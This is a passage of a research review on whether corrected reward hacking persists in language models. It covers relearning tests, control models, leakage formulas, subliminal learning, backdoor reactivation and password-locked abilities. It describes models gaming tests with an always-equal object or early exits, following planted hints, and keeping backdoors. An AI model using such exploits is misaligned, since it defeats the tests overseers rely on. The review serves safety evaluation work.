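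The model had almost no chance of guessing a seven-digit code, but it had probably seen many of the codes in pretraining, since they appear in scientific papers. Before fine-tuning, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked it for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted it as having latent knowledge of a term if it gave the correct code even once. Withheld codes were more likely to appear for those terms. They counted a pass as soon as the model first gave the right code, so the 5.8% may include codes it later stopped giving.

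Nobody had trained this model to suppress the codes, so it can serve as a control. If a tester made a model unlearn some codes and then recovered 5.8% of them, that would be no higher than this background rate.

The same doubt applies to the always-equal object, because the model has probably seen it in ordinary code. Models can also find the same exploit independently, as when two models in the study by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues both found the early exit. A model that starts cheating again may therefore rediscover the object even if corrective training removed every trace of its earlier use. This is especially likely if the model relearns through rewards, because it then tries different programs and learns from those that pass, which it doesn't do when fine-tuned on fixed examples.

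A tester could look for the object in the model's output before the original training, but would need many samples. If the model uses the object in 1% of its programs, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including at least one that does, and raising the chance to 95% takes about 300. Even if the object never appears, the model might be able to use it but not do so until training on the hardcoding examples makes passing the tests its only goal. The tester therefore has to train the control model on those examples and then check whether it uses the object.

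### A character built from hints

Fine-tuning on a narrow behavior can change how a model behaves in situations absent from the training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models trained to pick the riskier of two options could later describe themselves as risky. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned a character, such as a flatterer or a confident fabricator, from data in one field and then showed it in others, including health advice and car maintenance.

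If the hardcoding examples suggest a programmer who will do anything to pass the tests, the model may also do other things such a programmer would do, such as hiding its shortcuts, using stranger exploits or leaving flippant comments in the code. These details could all match the old behavior without having survived from it.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows how few hints this can take. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, somebody insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The conversations covered subjects such as medicine and home safety, and their scenarios did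 not appear in any of the stories.

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closer to producing a detail that is absent from the training data. In the stories, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets and never complains, but hesitates at the keyboard or shows dislike in some other way. After fine-tuning on these stories, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet work when offered a choice, although nobody in the stories makes such a choice.

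This explanation covers only details that fit the character. A careless, joking programmer might well write a pointless comment, but has no reason to mention tides. *Story Imprinting* relied on the same reasoning when it gave characters nonsensical habits, such as talking about bees whenever somebody told them not to do something. If the model also began to talk about bees, the habit very likely came from the stories and was not a side effect of fine-tuning. A tester should still avoid relearning data that resembles a famous character, since a model that recognizes a fictional pirate might supply the pirate's exact catchphrases.

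The control model also has to learn the new behavior about as strongly as the corrected model does. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait in the field they trained on and in other fields. The relation was close to a straight line after a standard statistical transformation of the two rates. So if the corrected model hardcodes in 80% of its programs and the control model in only 30%, we would expect the corrected model to cheat more in other ways too, even if none of the old cheat survived. The tester can train the control model until the rates match, or compare both models at the points where each first hardcodes in 30% of its programs.

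### Traits hidden in the relearning data

A tester who needs a few dozen hardcoding examples might find it easiest to ask the original cheating model for them. The tester could tell it to use no other trick and to delete every comment, but the examples could still carry traces of that model.

Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one copy of a model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy on the rest. When they ask the fresh copy for its favorite animal, it may name cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

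Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instruction. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same instruction as its training, but in only about 13% with no instruction, compared with 9% before fine-tuning.

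Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. They also varied how closely the student was related to the teacher, which wrote the numbers. As controls, they trained other students the same way on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table counts the runs in which a student's preference for the chosen animal was stronger than every control's.

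| Relation between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of pretraining data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using an unrelated model to write the data therefore greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it. Students with different initial weights and a different data order beat every control in 5,010 runs; by chance, this would rarely happen in more than 586. The largest gain was 61 points.

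Cleaning the data may not be enough either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. Students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference in three variants of one small model, and 5–36% in another family of models. Similarly, the cheating model's examples might favor certain variable names or code layouts, which could carry a signal even after every comment is removed. Both studies mainly tested broad preferences, such as a favorite animal, so they do not show whether an exact phrase like "tides permitting" could pass between models this way.

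Hidden traits also complicate the choice of control model. A control with different initial weights would absorb less from the cheating model's examples than the corrected model does, and the tester would mistake the difference for persistence. The sister model is a better control because it started from the same pretrained weights, but the corrected model might absorb even more because it descends directly from the cheating model that wrote the examples. It is safer to have people write the hardcoding examples, or to have the sister model write them, since it never learned the comment and so can't pass it on.

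### Subtracting what the control model gains

Fazel and colleagues combine the comparison into one formula. Let F be a score for how much of the forgotten material a model shows, u the unlearned model and g the retrained model. Let u′ and g′ be the same models after identical further training. Then

leakage = [F(u′) − F(u)] − [F(g′) − F(g)].

The first bracket is the unlearned model's total gain, whatever its causes. The second is the gain of a model that had nothing to recover. Subtracting the second from the first removes whatever the further training teaches, implies or brings out equally in both models.

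Suppose the company applies this to the coding model, using the sister model instead of a retrained one. F is the percentage of programs that contain a given detail, and the numbers are invented.

| Detail | Corrected model | Sister model | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-equal object | 3% → 30% | 1% → 21% | 27 − 20 = 7 points |
| "Tides permitting" | 0% → 12% | 0% → 0% | 12 − 0 = 12 points |

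The comment is stronger evidence of persistence than the object, even though the object came back in far more programs. Most of the object's increase also appeared in the sister model, which had never learned the old cheat. Without the sister model for comparison, an observer would have found the object more convincing.

Leakage counts only what the further training adds. For the always-equal object, the final rates differ by 9 points, because the corrected model was already 2 points ahead before relearning and then gained 7 more than the sister model. In general,

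difference after relearning = difference before relearning + leakage.

The difference between the models before relearning matters when corrective training barely worked. If a corrected model uses the object in 25% of its programs before relearning and 30% afterwards, its use rises by 5 points, compared with 20 for the same sister model. Its leakage is therefore −15 points, even though it used the object more than the sister model both before and after relearning. Low or negative leakage therefore doesn't prove that the behavior was removed.

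Fazel and colleagues also divide leakage by the amount there was to forget, which is the original model's score minus the retrained model's. If the cheating model had used the object in 61% of its programs, the 7 points of leakage would be about 12% of the 60-point gap between that model and the sister model.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of further training. Fazel and colleagues tried 48 versions and reported the worst result for each method, but picking the worst of many results exaggerates leakage if some of the variation is luck. To avoid this, they used half of 1,000 forgotten facts to choose the version and reported results on the other half. A company that tries several sets of hardcoding examples would need a similar precaution, such as choosing the set using one group of details and reporting results on another.

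Control models also differ from one another, so one is not enough. If the company trains 20 sister models and the corrected model is no different from them, it still has a 1 in 21 chance of showing the detail most often. For "tides permitting", the sister models would probably all stay at zero, so any repeated appearance in the corrected model would stand out. For the always-equal object, they might range from 5% to 35%, so a return to 30% would be very weak evidence that the behavior persisted.

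Subtracting the control model's rate also fails when that rate rises too high. If the control model ends up writing "All tests should now pass" in 98% of its programs, the corrected model's rate can be at most 2 percentage points higher, even if the corrected model fully retained the old closing line.

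## Can a behavior persist although its details do not return?

Suppose the corrected coding model trains on the hardcoding examples, begins to list expected answers, and never writes "tides permitting" again. The company can't conclude from this that the old cheat is gone, because in the invented figures used earlier, the detail failed to return in 40% of the models where the cheat had persisted. Researchers can see how such failures happen in small networks, whose weights they can inspect directly.

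### What small networks still hold

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. The models got worse at counting "a", but when fine-tuning had used small steps, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons improved their counts of "a". Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning often adds a thin layer, which they call a wrapper, over an ability that stays intact.

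*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used networks simple enough that the stored knowledge can be read from the weights. The input is a row of variables, each true or false. The network should answer yes if every variable in at least one group, called a clause, is true. After training, a neuron that detects a clause has large positive weights on that clause's variables, so the clauses are visible in the first layer.

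The researchers made each network unlearn one clause by gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation. For task vectors, they found the weight changes that would strengthen the clause and applied the opposite changes. For distillation, they trained a fresh network to imitate the original on data that left the clause out. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each network for up to 60 steps and counted the clause as recovered once the network output "yes" for 80% of the inputs that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of steps to recovery.

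| Unlearning method | Distance from original weights | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on other clauses only | Trained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 steps | 37 steps, but 54% of runs failed | 9 steps |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 steps | 14 steps, but 17% of runs failed | 10 steps |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 steps | every run failed | every run failed |

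The distance is a cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It would not detect a uniform shrinking of the weights, but such shrinking preserves what a network has stored.

Gradient ascent hardly moved the weights, so the network still encoded the erased clause. But training on other clauses failed to bring it back in 54% of runs. Someone who saw only those networks' outputs could have mistaken suppression for removal.

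Kodama and colleagues also measured how much of the weights' movement during fine-tuning lay along the line unlearning had followed. For the erased clause, this fraction averaged at least 0.98 when the training data contained only other clauses. Random movement would give about 0.3 to 0.4, because each comparison involved only four to eight weights. Fine-tuning therefore mostly reversed the unlearning, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more steps.

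None of the distilled networks passed, which suggests that training on other clauses did not simply make networks output "yes" more often. If it had, some of the distilled networks should have passed too, because the recovery figures count only correct yeses and a network that output "yes" for every input would pass.

### Details suppressed in separate places

The erased clause returned more often when it shared variables with the others. After gradient ascent, training on the other clauses failed to bring it back in 54% of runs without shared variables and 17% of runs with them. After the task-vector method, the figures were 17% and zero. This fits the worked example of a common push, in which relearning some items helps the rest only through what they share.

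Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss facts hidden in separate places, although it recovered the birthdays that their model hid one by one.

Something similar could happen to the coding model by accident. Suppose the honest solutions also followed a strict style guide that banned jokes in comments. Corrective training might then suppress the cheat through one set of weights and the comment through another. Training on the hardcoding examples could undo the first change but not the second, so the cheat would return without the comment. To check for this, a tester could also train the model on harmless programs with casual comments that don't mention tides, and see whether the old comment returns.

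### A simpler cheat gets there first

In some of the fine-tuning data that Jain and colleagues used, "b" always appeared one more time than "a". A model could therefore get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. Models that had rarely practiced counting "b" in pretraining relied on this shortcut and failed when the pattern was absent. Models with more practice learned to count "b" properly if some of the fine-tuning examples broke the pattern.

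A model can fit the hardcoding examples as easily by listing the answers as by using the always-equal object. Training changes the weights only while the model still makes errors on its data, so once it lists the answers correctly, the weights change little. Training may therefore never bring back the always-equal object, even if the weights still hold everything required to use it. The counting results suggest that the object is more likely to return if the model once used it heavily, though counting letters is a distant analogy.

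After relearning, the tester could set tasks that hide the expected answers. The model couldn't hardcode them, so it might fall back on the object. The sister model would need the same tasks, because it might discover the object for itself.

Training for longer doesn't always help, because the control model can catch up. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories with twists, fine-tuned them to leave the twists out, and then trained them to include them again. Under one of the fine-tuning methods, the corrected model and a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of relearning, the corrected model's rate was 56% and the control's was 31%. After 3,000 steps, the rates were 75% and 81%, so a tester who looked only then would have found no excess recovery. Nearly all the percentages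 in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably rests on very few stories.

### The wrong data or the wrong tool

Yoon and colleagues found that relearning data resembling the forgotten text restored almost everything after about 24 steps, while data written in the same form as the test questions had a much weaker effect. For the coding model, this means that the layout of the old cheating programs matters more than the layout of the prompts used to look for the comment. If the old cheats were edits to large projects, a few dozen short functions may be poor relearning data.

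The tool also matters. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, and then measured how often its output for B was higher on an input that contained B than on one that did not. A score of 0.5 is chance.

When the compressing half of the network stayed fixed during suppression, the score fell to 0.505. Restoring one number, the constant added to B's output, raised it to 0.815. When the compressing half could change too, the same repair left the score at 0.501, and a linear predictor given the four compressed numbers scored only 0.511. More flexible predictors still detected traces of B, so the network held some information that the repair and the linear predictor had largely missed.

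Samanta and colleagues also tried a smoother output function. With it, suppression shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its former size, but the score stayed at 0.851, so the feature was still easy to detect. A comment could persist in the same way, too weakly to appear in the generated programs but still detectable by its exposure.

### A model too damaged to show anything

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for signs inside a model that distinguish real resistance to relearning from general collapse. For each weight i, they calculate how strongly the model's error L on a set of texts responds to a small change in that weight:

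F_i = average of (∂L/∂θ_i)².

They then compare the whole list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖ × 100%.

They calculated the shift separately for the forgotten subject, for related material that the model should keep, and for ordinary text. After applying 12 unlearning methods to a Llama model, they ran a relearning attack on 11 of the resulting models and measured how much accuracy each regained on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions.

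| Effect of unlearning | Shift on the forgotten subject | Shift on ordinary text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change (3 models) | up to 0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Change mainly near the forgotten subject (5 models) | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| General collapse (3 models) | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The models in the top and bottom rows both regained almost no accuracy. Those in the top row had never stopped giving the answers, so they had nothing to regain. Those in the bottom row had become very bad at predicting even ordinary text. Their apparent resistance came with general damage, which only the large shift on ordinary text shows.

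Across the 11 models, those with a larger shift on the forgotten subject tended to recover more (Spearman rank correlation 0.65). Much of this correlation may come from the three models in which unlearning had done nothing. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a large internal change as proof of removal, a point Ataee and Triantafillou also make. Siddiqui and colleagues found that networks resisted relearning better when their weights had moved farther. The two findings don't conflict, because a shift in sensitivity is not the same as a distance between weights.

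A model's loss of its general abilities does not prove that the behavior was removed either. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found models that lost both the material they were meant to forget and their general abilities, then regained both after brief fine-tuning. Prompting could not restore these models, and others did not recover even after fine-tuning. If the coding model can no longer write working programs, the absence of the comment is little evidence of removal. The tester could first check that the model can still learn a new arbitrary comment from a few examples.

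### When removal is more credible

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a small language model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a retrained model that saw only the English. The researchers trained two students to imitate the retrained model's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights. The other started from random weights, which makes it the clearest reference case.

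Both students learned to match the retrained model almost perfectly. All three models then trained on Korean. The student that began with the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the one that began with random weights learned about as slowly as the retrained model. The same happened with arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division. Two models can therefore give nearly identical answers and still differ greatly in what their weights hold.

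Slow relearning alone would not establish removal, but here there is also a reason to expect it. Let Y be the original answer, such as which of two comments the model learned, O the teacher's outputs, and S the student's weights. If the student's starting weights and training texts do not depend on Y, everything it learns about Y must come through O. So

I(S; Y) ≤ I(O; Y).

The student cannot hold more information about the old answer than the teacher's outputs contain. If the teacher never learned the answer, its outputs contain no information about it, so the student holds none either.

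A company would normally have only a suppressed model to use as the teacher, and that model's outputs may still carry traces of the behavior. The student copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, so it could pick up a faint preference for "tides". *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the researchers, argues that hidden traits pass only between models that started from the same weights, but Tang and colleagues found exceptions.

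Some students of suppressed models relearned almost as slowly as the retrained model. The arithmetic results were weaker when the teacher had unlearned by RMU. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it was supposed to have forgotten, while a better teacher solved 1.3%.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also tests a cheaper compromise, which damages the suppressed model's weights θ before training it to imitate its undamaged self:

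θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights the noise replaces. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning about as well as the retrained model while using 60–80% of the computation. With a larger pretrained model, the method still slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but it lowered the model's score on a general exam by nearly 5% and was not clearly better than competing methods.

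### Knowledge and tendency

To cheat, a model needs both the knowledge of how to do it and a tendency to do it, and corrective training can affect these separately. Jain and colleagues define a model as having an ability if a simple linear readout from some layer gives the right answer, whatever the model outputs. Deeb and Roger likewise treat ordinary unlearning tests as measuring a model's propensity to use what it knows.

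For the coding model, the share of programs that contain the old comment is

share of programs that cheat × share of cheats with the comment.

The hardcoding examples teach any model to cheat more often. Suppose that after relearning, the corrected model and its sister both cheat in 80% of their programs, and that "tides permitting" appears in 15% of the corrected model's cheats but in none of its sister's. The comment then appears in 12% of the corrected model's programs. This is strong evidence that the corrected model retained something specific about the old cheat, but it does not show that the model still tended to cheat before the new examples taught it to.

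Strictly speaking, the comment's return also shows that the small habit of adding those two words to cheats survived. Showing that the broader tendency survived requires different evidence, such as a return to cheating after training on honest chemistry answers. The table shows what a tester might see if relearning fully revived whatever had persisted.

| What persisted | After hardcoding examples | After honest chemistry answers |
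|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and tendency | Cheats, some with the comment | Cheats, some with the comment |
| Knowledge only | Cheats, some with the comment | Does not cheat |
| Tendency only | Cheats, without the comment | Cheats, without the comment |
| Neither | Cheats about as much as the sister model | Does not cheat |

After the hardcoding examples, a model that kept only the knowledge looks the same as one that kept both the knowledge and the tendency. A model that kept only the tendency is easier to miss, because it has lost every detail of the old cheat but may still look for ways around the tests. To find it, the tester has to compare how readily the corrected model and its sister take up cheats that neither has used before, such as ending the test run early.

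The distinction matters most for the always-equal object, because a programmer might reasonably ask the model to explain it. If the model can describe the object but never uses it to pass a test, even after further training, the correction has achieved what the company wanted, although the knowledge is still in the weights.

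## What has been shown for reward hacking and other trained behaviors?

A limited search found no study that corrects a reward-hacking model, retrains it on a different cheat and checks whether the details of the old cheat return. The closest experiments either show the model its old behavior again or look for something too general to count as an untaught detail. The most relevant study, by He and colleagues, corrects a cheating model in several ways and then trains it further.

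### A model that follows planted hints

He and colleagues made a model organism that cheats on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 2,000 questions. Four in five began with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, and the model learned to pick that option. The hints belonged to four families:

- **Grader code:** a fragment of a program that accepts only the planted answer.
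- **Metadata:** a data field that lists the planted answer as correct.
- **Authority claims:** a statement that somebody such as a Stanford professor has vouched for the planted answer.
- **System notes:** a message saying that the question has already been graded and giving the planted answer.

The training answers also had a distinctive style. He and colleagues took reasoning written by GPT-5 and inserted a passage in which the model notices the hint, decides to follow it, and then pretends to keep working. They drew each step from a list of about ten stock sentences, one of which begins "I notice the injected hint says".

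To measure the cheating, they asked 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. The exploit rate is

exploit rate = questions on which the hint changes a correct answer to the planted one / questions answered correctly without the hint.

GPT-OSS-20B followed some hints before any of this training. It answered 115 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, and adding a hint changed 30 of those answers to the planted one. That is an exploit rate of 26.1%, compared with 70.3% for the organism.

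### Correcting the model

He and colleagues then corrected the organism with 1,000 other questions that contained hints. They compared several methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on honest reasoning that ends in the true answer.
- **Gradient ascent**, applied to the old cheating answers, left the exploit rate at 44.7%.
- **GRPO**, a form of reward training, has the model write four answers to each question. It gives the true answer a reward of +1 and the planted one −1, then makes the better-scoring answers more likely.
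- **Prefix-SFT** shows the model the beginning of a cheating answer, followed by a corrective sentence and an honest solution. The model trains only on the part after the beginning.
- **PEARL**, the paper's own method, combines the last two ideas. The model has to finish cheating answers that it did not begin, and earns a reward if it recovers.

PEARL first collects cheating answers from the organism and cuts them off at random points. During reward training, the model answers each question from the start and also continues two of these unfinished cheats. It compares answers only with others from the same starting point, using the formula

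advantage = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is an answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the model starts from the beginning and gets all four answers right. All the rewards are equal, so there is nothing to learn, and PEARL discards the group. If two of four continuations of an unfinished cheat recover and two do not, the rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages have the same values, and the model learns to recover more often. A model that has almost stopped cheating can therefore still learn from cheats it would no longer begin.

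### What further training brought back

He and colleagues gave the corrected models two kinds of further training, in separate runs. One used 6,000 worked solutions to math and programming problems unrelated to the hints. The other used the 2,000 questions originally used to create the organism. The table gives average exploit rates over three runs for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Correction | Before further training | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 organism examples |
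|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | not reported | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% could have happened without the suppressed cheat surviving from the organism. Correction had taught the model to ignore hints better than the original GPT-OSS-20B did, and the reasoning examples may simply have weakened that lesson, moving the model back towards its ordinary behavior. Even after the rise, its rate was less than half the 26.1% of a model that never had the organism's training.

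The right comparison is with the original GPT-OSS-20B after training on the same 6,000 reasoning examples, which He and colleagues do not report. That control might have ended well below 26.1%. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone failed as a correction, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8% and damaging accuracy on questions without hints. Training on the reasoning examples then lowered the exploit rate to 5.2%, far below the original Qwen model's 19.8%. This training can evidently reduce hint-following a great deal, at least in a damaged model. If it did the same to the original GPT-OSS-20B, the corrected model's 11.1% might still exceed the control's rate, which would be excess recovery. The result therefore neither establishes persistence nor rules it out.

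After training on the 2,000 organism examples, the model followed hints 35.5% of the time, compared with 26.1% for the original model. But these examples contain the whole behavior, including its stock sentences, so any model might learn to cheat from them. The original model would also have had a head start in this training, because it already followed some hints.

Making the organism shows what these 2,000 examples do to the original model, but it is not a matched control for relearning because the training settings differed, according to the appendices. To make the organism, He and colleagues went through the examples three times in batches of 32, or about 188 weight updates. For relearning, they went through them once in batches of 128, or about 16 updates. The original model reaches 70.3% after 188 updates, but we don't know what it would reach after 16.

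PEARL's lower rates are useful to a developer who wants a correction to last, but they do not show that the cheat is gone. PEARL rewards a model for abandoning a cheat halfway as well as for never starting one, so a model could earn the reward while its weights still held both the cheat and a strong habit of dropping it. PEARL's advantage also depends on the model. In Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 organism examples.

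### Details that nobody followed

The appendices don't break results down by hint family, so they don't show whether a model that relearned to follow hints from professors also went back to following hints in grader code. Even if it did, this would be fairly weak evidence that the behavior had persisted, since a model could easily generalize from one kind of hint to another, and the original model followed some hints anyway.

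The stock sentences would have been much better untaught details to look for. Math and programming solutions are very unlikely to mention an "injected hint", so if a corrected model wrote that sentence again after training on such solutions, and the original model did not, the obvious explanation would be the organism's training. But the exploit rate depends only on which option the model chooses, so nobody knows whether the sentences also returned when the rate rose to 11.1%.

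He and colleagues did examine the reasoning on 30 questions with hints. They asked another model whether the reasoning was heading towards the planted answer, even when the final answer was correct. This was true of 33% of the organism's correct answers and at most 7% after any of the corrections. The organism gets only about 14% of such questions right, so the 33% probably rests on a handful of answers. They also recorded the direction of the reasoning rather than its wording, and reported results for the corrections themselves, not for later relearning.

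### Harmful answers after insecure code

The study's second organism at first looks like a better test. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 programming requests answered with code containing hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. For example, it might suggest taking expired medicines when told that somebody was bored. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behavior "emergent misalignment."

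A judge model scored 800 of the organism's answers to eight open questions and rated 29.5% as misaligned. No single trigger caused the misaligned answers, so the researchers corrected the organism with 500 general examples of safe, helpful advice. They then trained it again on the 6,000 examples of insecure code, for up to three passes. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Insecure-code examples | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | PEARL |
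|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45% | 3.83% | 1.02% |
| 2,000 | 13.31% | 7.21% | 1.15% |
| 6,000 | 19.11% | 10.48% | 1.42% |
| 18,000 | 26.52% | 14.82% | 1.67% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers climbed back to about half the organism's rate. These answers do not count as untaught details, even though the relearning data was all code and contained no advice about medicines or boredom. The original model, which had never learned to give such answers, gave them even more often after the same training, so the insecure code is enough to produce them.

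The formula for leakage that Fazel and colleagues proposed makes the comparison exact. With the original model as the control, leakage after supervised fine-tuning is

(14.82 − 3.83) − (26.52 − 1.45) = −14.08 percentage points.

None of the other correction methods that He and colleagues tried left a model with a higher rate than the original model after 18,000 examples. The gap also remained when a different judge, a large Qwen model, scored the answers. The rates after 18,000 examples were then 30.25% for the original model and 13.28% for the model corrected with supervised fine-tuning.

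Some of the old tendency may still have survived. The 500 examples taught the model to give careful advice on many subjects, which could mask an old tendency as well as make a new one harder to train. But these results give no reason to think that the harmful answers returned because of the old training.

The unrelated reasoning examples are a fairer test because nothing in them encourages harmful advice. After supervised fine-tuning, they lowered the misalignment rate from 3.62% to 0.88%. Only a clear rise would have been much evidence about whether the misalignment had persisted.

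Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, studied what makes this kind of correction work. He gave a Qwen model emergent misalignment by training it on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary conversations, then compared ways of repairing it. Brief training on correct medical answers reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 12.5 points more than the same amount of training on ordinary conversations. The correct answers worked almost equally well whether they were to the questions the model had learned to answer badly or to other medical questions.

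This suggests that the repair mostly acted on something all the bad answers had in common. In the worked example of a common push, suppressed details survive under that condition, and relearning can bring them back. Individual pieces of bad advice might therefore persist in the repaired model, but this is a guess, because Epifano compared repairs and did not follow particular pieces of advice through relearning.

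### Abilities locked behind a password

An older line of work used models that were certain to have the hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. The models would have seemed incompetent to someone who didn't know the password, but using it would confirm that the ability was still there.

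The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries little information.

The experiment closest to a test for untaught details used models whose ability in each of several subjects (in one case, mathematics and programming) was locked with a separate password. After training on 512 good answers from one subject, the models usually did about as well across all the subjects as after training on a mixture. Suppression learned under separate passwords can therefore still have a common part that relearning reverses, although the models with separate passwords were also less securely locked to begin with.

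Unlocking a hidden ability seems to require training on material that overlaps somewhat with what was locked. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on good answers from a subject they had not locked, this did little to unlock the locked subjects. The models had extended their poor performance to the new subject too, so training on it was not an easier way to recover the hidden ability.

These experiments restored general competence. Any capable model would arrive at the same correct solution to a math problem, so that solution is not an arbitrary detail. The locked models also kept practicing the hidden ability on prompts with the password throughout the locking, so training preserved it, whereas a corrected reward hacker gets no regular practice at its old cheat. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as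 models locked by fine-tuning, so how the ability was hidden also matters.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with rewards, without giving the model good answers to copy. This often worked for programming but did poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved the problems. Reward can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so a corrected model that never tries its old exploit might also fail to recover it this way, even if a few examples of cheating would bring it back.

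### Reactivated backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers remove backdoors with corrective training called purification, and measure success by how often the trigger still works. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that a trigger can stop working while traces of the backdoor remain in the model. It proposes a Retuning Attack, which tunes the purified model again to see how easily the backdoor comes back.

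*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a more recent example in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After older defenses, 50 poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger work most of the time again. The trigger recovered much more slowly after the paper's own defense, OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. The paper concludes that the older defenses had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

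That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is how quickly the model relearned the backdoor. Every poisoned example contains both the trigger and the attacker's output, so 50 of them might also install the backdoor in a clean model. The comparison includes the backdoored model without any defense, but not a clean model.

Backdoors would allow a stricter test, because both the trigger and the output can be arbitrary. An experimenter could plant two unrelated backdoors in a model, purify it until neither works, and then reteach only one. If the other backdoor also returned, but the same examples did not produce it in a model that never had either, the relearning data could not explain its return.

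### Reward hackers that stopped and started again

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied the case closest to the invented coding model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen programming model by reward, using tests with the three loopholes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues studied: the always-equal object, the early exit and the configuration file. The model was cheating in at least a quarter of its programs by step 164, and in about 40% by step 180.

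At that point they made copies of the model and continued to train each copy under different rules. One copy received rewards from a complete set of tests without the loopholes. Its rate of cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the faulty tests. The model was cheating in a quarter of its programs again after only 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. By the measure that Ebbinghaus used, its savings were

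(164 − 22) / 164 = 87%.

This return is striking, but as with other evidence from speed, it may have a cause other than persistence. The comparison model had received no reward training at all, while the corrected model had trained for about 260 steps by the time the faulty tests came back. Some of what it learned in those steps might help any model find a loophole. A better control would be a model trained for 260 steps on the complete tests, without ever seeing a loophole, and then switched to the faulty ones.

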